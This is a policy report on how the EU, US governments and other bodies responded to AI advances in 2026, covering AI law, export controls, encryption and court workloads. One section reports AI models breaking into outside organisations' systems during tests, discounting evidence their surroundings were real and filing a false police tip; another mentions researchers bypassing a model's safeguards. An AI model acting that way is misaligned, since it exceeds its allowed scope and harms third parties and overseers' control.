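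ChatGPT ran on a model of this kind. If an employer had used it to rank applicants, the employer's system would have counted as high-risk, but OpenAI had not built the model for that purpose and might have had no obligations under the draft. The employer would have had to vouch for a model it could not inspect. This definition failure arose before the law was finished.

EU governments had begun discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI in 2021. Six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a negotiating position that applied some of the rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. The European Parliament proposed specific duties for developers in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect Europe's AI companies, but negotiators settled on binding rules in December.

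Under those rules, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in stages:

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT's release |
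|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the rules | 12 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| August 2027 | Models on sale before August 2025 must comply | 56 |

The EU was lucky that it was still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT came out. If it had finished the Act in mid-2022, it would have needed a new proposal and another round of negotiations to cover ChatGPT. The episode is good evidence that lawmakers can adapt a bill they are still negotiating, but it doesn't show how quickly they could amend a finished law.

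The Act's rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers before the EU's rules on AI in hiring apply.

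### A threshold based on training

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model available when the negotiators chose this number, took about twice that. A threshold based on training operations is useful because developers know roughly how many they will need before training starts, officials can check the figure against the computers used, and models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

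The same amount of training computation now produces a more capable model than it used to. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in August 2024 would take less than a tenth as many by December 2026. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but even the slowest rate would cut the requirement to a quarter over the same period.

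The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a third of the threshold. A month later, with comparatively little extra training, DeepSeek turned it into R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 model on several tests of mathematics and programming.

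R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often give better results when they run for longer. The threshold doesn't count the computing operations this takes, because they happen after training. It also doesn't count improvements in the software that lets a model use a web browser or divide a job among several copies of itself.

The Act lets the Commission respond without a new law. It can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, regardless of its training, based on its test results, number of users and other criteria. It can also change the threshold or add other measures through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. Six months is quick for legislation, but at the recent pace, the length of tasks AI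 can complete would roughly triple in that time.

It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, because cheaper chips push more ordinary models above it while better training methods let dangerous models stay below it. Designating individual models avoids this problem, but officials then have to notice and assess each one.

### The Commission's first investigations

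The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

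The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

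The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it would offer less protection for tests of a model customers were already using. It also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so an accidental break-out would hardly qualify.

If the companies win this argument, the EU will have no way to act on some of the most serious risks. In a take-off, a developer would use its best model to do AI research for months before selling it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law research institute, wants governments to require incident reports and to get more information about how companies use their models internally.

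### The United States in June 2026

The United States responded to its jump within about two months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly gave no authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

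Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both versions for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

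The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. The company also points out that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of such a bypass, so officials had no agreed standard for when to step in.

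On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

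### Whether access to a model is an export

Export rules normally require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence and involves no public consultation.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with the letter. One regulation the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from everywhere. In addition, a user who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model itself. Officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export for much the same reason.

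Commerce could reply that someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct from the version a customer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States that version does not count as a deemed export, so the possibility of copying a model probably does not make access to it a deemed export.

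Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and thinks the law could plausibly cover some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require the government to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

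In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a rule that might have helped, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some models' weights (their parameters) on the list of controlled technology. Even that rule would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, since customers never receive the weights.

### Licensing by another name

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the law and national security site Lawfare. He set out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that the steps together let the government set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, even though no single step created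 a licence. The scheme is formally voluntary, but after what happened to Anthropic, refusing would be a large risk for a company.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that the June order was setting up compulsory approval all along, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

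The administration says that the scheme is voluntary and that it used export controls against Anthropic only as a last resort. It finished the framework in August but has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In November the White House declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

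Conner's argument about how companies are likely to behave is persuasive, although two cases in one month are not much evidence. It would look weaker if a company released a comparable model without consulting the government and faced no consequences. The system lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable for the applicant, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review.

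The scheme is labelled voluntary, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The government would need a law to back a compulsory scheme, as Just Security points out, and the order cites none. The administration has so far managed this authority failure by relying on companies' cooperation and on export rules that may not apply.

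### State laws on frontier AI

Some American states have also passed laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It also relies on a threshold for training operations, which at 10^26 is ten times the EU's.

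Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours.

In the most prominent incident of these laws' first year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The laws do not cover this incident, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). Most of California's categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and there are signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators apparently did not expect that a model being tested could cause trouble outside the company without hurting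 anyone.

California's technology department must review the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature still has to pass them. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Renting chips from abroad

Controls on AI chips are a simpler example of definition failure. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from shipping its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The aim was to keep Chinese organisations from using large amounts of advanced computing power, but the rule controlled where the chips went. A Chinese AI company could therefore rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet without anyone breaking the rule.

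Officials knew about the gap by October 2023, when Commerce asked for public comments on it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. In November Commerce issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The licence still applies to the chips, but whether one is required now depends on whom the data centre serves.

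The gap had been open for just over four years. By the time the rule took effect, Chinese companies had already used rented chips to train several generations of models. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

Commerce's treatment of Fable is hard to reconcile with its treatment of chips. In June, it treated using an American model over the internet as an export without first changing the regulations, although for four years it had not treated using an American chip over the internet as one.

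### Detailed rules and improvised powers

The EU wrote detailed rules in advance, while the US government improvised with powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

| | EU AI Act | US export controls on Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44 months from ChatGPT to the power to enforce | 3 days from release to withdrawal |
| Legality | A clear statute, with a dispute about testing | A disputed reading of rules on exports |
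| Predictability | Published duties, a year before any fines | No public standard |

The contrast in speed is partly misleading because it compares the time it took to create a power with the time it took to use one. Since August, the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but nobody yet knows how fast it would do so in an emergency. Its first inquiry is a discouraging sign, since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July and formal proceedings still have not begun.

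Washington's speed also depended on Anthropic running Fable on computers it controlled, which meant the company could switch it off within hours. A letter could not have recalled an open model that people had already copied around the world. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models, and Axios reported in August that the White House's framework excludes them (*Scoop*, 2026). The best open models are only months behind the leading models, so a dangerous capability could be beyond the reach of this approach within a year.

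Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same thing, the order took Fable away from its users for 19 days and prevented almost no harm. If Sacks is right, waiting for a full investigation could have been much worse. A government that uses emergency powers will inevitably act on some false alarms, so it matters how quickly it can correct them.

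Companies can plan around the European rules more easily than the American ones. A developer that intends to release a model in summer 2027 can look up its duties under the AI Act now. In the United States, it has to ask officials whether the model will count as "covered", and the threshold is classified. One person told Axios that the framework's definition amounted to telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they made one. By late June, some in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

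Published rules make regulation predictable only while they stay in force. The Biden administration required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the rule 15 months later. Nine months before the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect, the EU proposed postponing them.

### Whether existing law is flexible enough

Some lawyers think governments already have most of the powers they need. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out this view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and an AI model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they are meant to control. On this reading, officials were right to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Other existing laws are similarly broad. Hacking is a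 crime whatever tool the hacker uses, and the June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases that involve AI. Broad laws also don't rely on training thresholds, which can go out of date.

This argument is good for people who misuse AI, because courts can apply existing offences without deciding what a frontier model is. It is weaker when nobody intended the harm. If a model breaks into a company's systems during a badly designed test, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who intended the break-in. Criminal law also applies only after the damage is done, and gives officials no right to examine a model before its release.

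Flexible powers are also easy to use selectively. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. A court would struggle to tell whether the order reflected a real danger or a grudge, because there was no published standard to compare it with. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out how.

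Existing law may well give the government a few extra weeks in an emergency. It worked in June because Anthropic chose to comply with the government's order within hours. A company that went to court instead might have persuaded a judge to suspend the order, leaving the government with no clear power to keep the model offline.

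## Cybersecurity and encryption policy under the advances of 2026

By December 2026, AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption and were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them. Governments had planned for both problems but expected to have years to act. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, as the US government did in June 2026, but that doesn't undo discoveries the model has already made.

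### What the encryption timetable assumed

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open network. It also makes digital signatures possible, which show that a website belongs to a bank or that a software update came from its maker. Its security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product could take longer than the age of the universe. RSA, one of the two main families of public-key algorithms, relies on this problem, and the other family uses elliptic curves.

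A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Nobody has built one, but governments have been planning for years to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. They started early partly because adversaries can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives a rule for timing the switch. If data must stay secret for X years and the switch takes Y years, some data could be decrypted while it must still be secret when X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs eight years to switch would need Z to be at least 28.

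The official dates reflect a belief that Z was fairly large:

| Date | Who | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | US national security systems | New equipment supports post-quantum algorithms |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Inventory and first plan |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Highest-priority systems |
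| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Digital signatures in the most important systems |
| 2035 | Both countries | Everything, with a few exceptions |

The American dates for 2030 and 2031 come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026). The British dates come from *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, NIST's draft would also discourage common encryption methods, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

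Officials can follow progress in quantum computing because companies publish how large and reliable their machines are, but a mathematical discovery may come without warning.

### The weaknesses announced in December

Smaller findings had come earlier in the year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. NIST had disallowed the shorter keys for new signatures after 2013, so the finding mainly affected organisations that still used them almost 13 years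 later.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), without setting a date.

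The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out", and critical systems sooner.

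Much of what an outsider would want to know is still secret.

| Question | Public answer on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are weaker? | Not public, but NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them |
| How much would an attack cost? | Not public |
| Would it need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months"; they are withholding exact dates |
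| Has another country found them too? | Not public |

The available evidence on how badly RSA is weakened is not fully consistent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, which the NSA would be unlikely to do if it thought RSA had failed completely. A weakness can also reduce the computation needed for an attack by a factor of thousands and still leave far too much to carry out.

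*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the secrecy because NIST has said very little and the experts who know more cannot speak. An operator with 500 systems and money to replace only 50 this year needs to know which algorithms are weak to decide which systems to replace. However, publishing the details could help attackers, who would probably act faster than most operators. Withholding the details for a few months seems reasonable, but doing so until 2035, if the switch takes that long, would be harder to justify because other researchers may find the same weaknesses well before then.

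Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, cut several years from their plans. The British agency, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, kept its timetable and said only that the dates "aren't optional". Both responses could be sensible. AI companies are obvious targets for foreign spies and run mostly modern software, so switching quickly benefits them more and costs them less than it would a railway or a hospital.

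There is also some doubt about what to switch to. Two of the three main post-quantum standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack that lowered its long-term confidence in some of them. The British agency said the attack did not change its advice, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Organisations can hedge by combining an old and a new algorithm so an attacker must break both, although Moody and colleagues warn that this adds cost and complexity. They can also build systems in which algorithms are easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness.

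### Why the switch takes years

Moody and colleagues say that new cryptographic standards have historically taken 10 to 20 years to spread fully through information systems. The change can be almost invisible to ordinary users. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, because browsers and large online services update automatically. But that figure is a share of traffic, not of organisations, so a few very large companies could account for most of it.

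Other organizations must first find out where they use encryption. It may be in door locks, payment terminals, backup tapes and software that a contractor wrote 15 years ago. The June order gives US officials until March 2027 to define what a machine-readable list of a product's cryptography should contain. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be well into their own switch.

Then an organisation has to wait for its suppliers. An application can't use a new algorithm until its software library supports it, and sometimes the application also needs new security hardware and digital certificates. The system at the other end of the connection has to support the algorithm too, so most organisations will run old and new encryption side by side for years.

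Old equipment takes longest. NCSC warns that industrial sensors and controllers may be impossible to upgrade, hard to reach or built into larger machines. A regional water company might have 3,000 such devices, of which 1,000 can't be upgraded. If it started in January 2027 and its engineers could replace 20 devices a month, its timetable might look like this:

| Stage | Duration | Finished |
|---|---|---|
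| Find every use of encryption and write a plan | 18 months | June 2028 |
| Switch office systems and remote logins; test and buy new field devices | 12 months | June 2029 |
| Replace 1,000 field devices | 50 months | August 2033 |

These durations are guesses, but they show where extra money would help. With twice as many engineers, the company would finish in July 2031. Even if it replaced every device overnight, it would not finish until mid-2029, two years after Anthropic and OpenAI. The company would comfortably meet the British deadline of 2035, but would still suffer a timing failure if a practical attack appeared in 2030.

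An organization can reduce the danger by switching remote logins to new encryption first, since they are the easiest way in from outside. It cannot protect data that somebody has already copied.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Most break-ins use stolen passwords or software flaws rather than broken encryption, and governments rely on a chain of voluntary steps to deal with the flaws. Someone finds a flaw and tells the software's maker privately, often allowing 90 days before publishing it. The maker then releases an update that fixes it. The update also shows attackers where the flaw was, so every organisation that uses the software has to install it before they attack.

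AI has made finding software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them had no fix yet. This was partly because the discoveries were recent, but it also shows how quickly one company could create repair work for everyone else.

Reports of software flaws can overwhelm the people who receive them, especially volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for flaw reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number written by AI. Before the change, fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw.

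Official cataloguing has also fallen behind. The public list of known software flaws grew by about 18,000 entries in 2020 and 48,000 in 2025. NIST adds details such as how severe each flaw is, which helps organisations decide what to repair first. In March 2025 it said it was again working as fast as it had before a slowdown in 2024, but submissions had risen 32% that year and the backlog was still growing. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began to prioritise the most important ones. Like the unemployment offices of 2020, NIST lacked the capacity to keep up with demand, and this problem began before Mythos existed.

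The longest delay in fixing a software flaw is usually the last step, when organisations install the repair. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after repairs came out, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that the US government knew attackers were using. Mass attacks typically began within five days of a flaw becoming public. Some organisations never finish installing repairs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours dealing with a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a free component of much business software. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

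AI can write repairs for software flaws as well as find them, but the benefit is limited because customers still have to install the repairs. If a developer takes 30 days to write a repair and half its customers install it within another 55, it takes 85 days to protect half of them. Cutting the writing time to one day would reduce this only to 56 days. Hospitals and power companies would still have to test the update and find a time when they can safely switch a machine off.

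The same staff also have to repair any extra flaws. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 unrepaired flaws, learns of 300 new ones a month and repairs 300. If AI triples the number of new flaws and the organisation hires nobody, its backlog doubles in less than four months. It can ignore the least important flaws only if somebody has worked out which those are.

### How governments and banks responded in 2026

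In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI-powered attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told company boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident. In August more than 100 companies used similar language in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they had a commercial reason to sound alarmed.

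By November the British agency had slightly lengthened its estimate, predicting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, years of "tech on the cheap" left old weaknesses that AI can now find.

The main practical measure was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected organisations, including the bank JPMorganChase, so they could fix their systems before others had a similar model. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The June order on voluntary government testing is based on the same idea.

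Financial regulators moved quickly to warn banks but more slowly to test them. In April the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. The Bank of England will not run its resilience test until 2027, and the few months that the Five Eyes agencies thought organisations had may have passed by then. The June order on encryption also requires officials to propose, by March 2027, a rule that would make federal contractors accept reports of flaws from outsiders. This rule would improve disclosure but would not help with installing fixes.

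### AI models that left their tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what safeguards to add. In 2026, models entered real organisations' systems during some of these tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 26 August OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google also confirmed similar cases.

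In Anthropic's cases, staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. These incidents are therefore weak evidence that models want to escape, but much better evidence that a testing company can lose track of where its models are working.

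Detection was slow even when the harm was small. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police said Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, and called the delay unacceptable. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Most proposals for reporting duties focus on the deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's new law. That period starts only when the company learns of an incident. If a company takes 60 days to notice, the authorities hear about it on day 63, and a 24-hour deadline would only move that to day 61. Requiring companies to monitor tests and keep records of what models do online would make a much larger difference.

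It is also unclear whom a company must tell when its model enters another organisation's systems. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's AI Act may not cover tests. Neither law was written mainly to warn the affected organisation, which has the most urgent need to know. The public record consists largely of incidents that companies noticed and chose to disclose, so the real number could well be higher.

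### Whether AI helps defenders more

Many security researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually. Developers can use AI to search their own code for flaws before releasing it, with full access to the design, and each flaw they fix is gone for every user who updates. Earlier automated testing tools also alarmed people, but they are now a routine part of defence. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to test post-quantum encryption algorithms, because the world is just now choosing them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

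HAWK supports Green's argument, because AI exposed HAWK's weakness before anybody depended on it. The December findings support the argument less well, because they affect algorithms already in use. Defenders learned of them first only because two companies that report such findings to the US government happened to make them. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

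The optimistic view is probably right about software that somebody maintains and updates automatically, such as a web browser, but it is much less convincing for a pump controller whose maker went out of business in 2015. AI may find every flaw in that controller, but nobody will write a patch, so its owner has to disconnect or replace it.

How dangerous the transition becomes depends on how long defenders have the new capabilities before attackers do. Open models are only months behind the leading ones, and criminals can run them without any company's safeguards. A browser maker can patch most of its users' browsers in that time, but a water company would still be making an inventory of its systems.

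## Schools, courts and other public bodies facing sudden change

Many public bodies, including courts, tribunals, planning offices and patent offices, have to read whatever people send them. They have rarely needed to limit how much each person sends, because writing a lawsuit or a formal objection takes hours or days and most people don't bother. When AI does the writing, more people send something in, but the number of staff who read it stays the same.

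### How effort limits demand

A simple model of this comes from Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Someone with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, sue without one or do nothing. Suing alone is better than doing nothing if

p·v ≥ (1 − a)·d,

where *v* is the value of the claim, *p* is the chance of winning without a lawyer, *d* is the cost of drafting the documents in time and trouble, and *a* is the share of that cost that AI removes.

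Suppose a tenant has a 10% chance of winning on her own, or 50% with a lawyer who charges $10,000. She values the time it takes to draft a complaint herself at $1,500. She will sue alone if her claim is worth between $15,000 and $21,250. Below that range she does nothing, and above it she hires a lawyer. If AI removes 80% of the drafting work, the range becomes $3,000 to $24,250. Most of the change is at the lower end, where tenants would not otherwise have sued, so their cases add to the court's workload.

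The effort of bringing a case always discouraged people with trivial complaints, but it also discouraged people with strong ones who write badly or have no free time. So some of the extra cases come from people the courts should already have been helping.

### arXiv's cap on papers

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, is not a government body, but it publishes unusually clear figures. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

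Volunteer moderators screen papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv tried to reduce their work by refusing some types of computer science paper, requiring an established author to endorse each newcomer and threatening year-long bans for AI "slop". It then limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

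One reason is that the cap affects only people who submit a lot. If 34,000 people sent one paper each and 1,500 sent four each, a cap of two would cut the total from 40,000 to 37,000. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month, and at that rate they would be back at 40,000 within three months. Moderators could already limit prolific submitters before October, so some of the reduction may have happened by then.

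The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted large collaborations would, so a team of five could still send ten papers a month.

However, the cap may have worked better than it appears from the October total, because submissions often rise in October. They rose by about 17% from September to October in 2024, to roughly 24,000, compared with 4% in 2026. One earlier year is weak evidence, but the cap could have prevented several thousand submissions.

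Besides lowering the total, arXiv wanted to save moderators time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with weak papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. If those authors now send two weak papers instead of ten, moderators gain time even if everyone else sends slightly more.

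### Lawsuits without lawyers

American court records are a better test of whether AI causes this kind of growth. In 89 federal districts, civil cases in which someone represented themselves, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from 22,234 in fiscal year 2022 to 41,377 in 2025. Their share of all non-prisoner civil cases had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, but reached 16.8% in 2025.

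Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who have little access to chatbots. Self-representation rose relative to the prisoners' petitions by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, roughly following the growth in ChatGPT's use. Allowing for earlier trends reduces the 2025 figure to 5.7.

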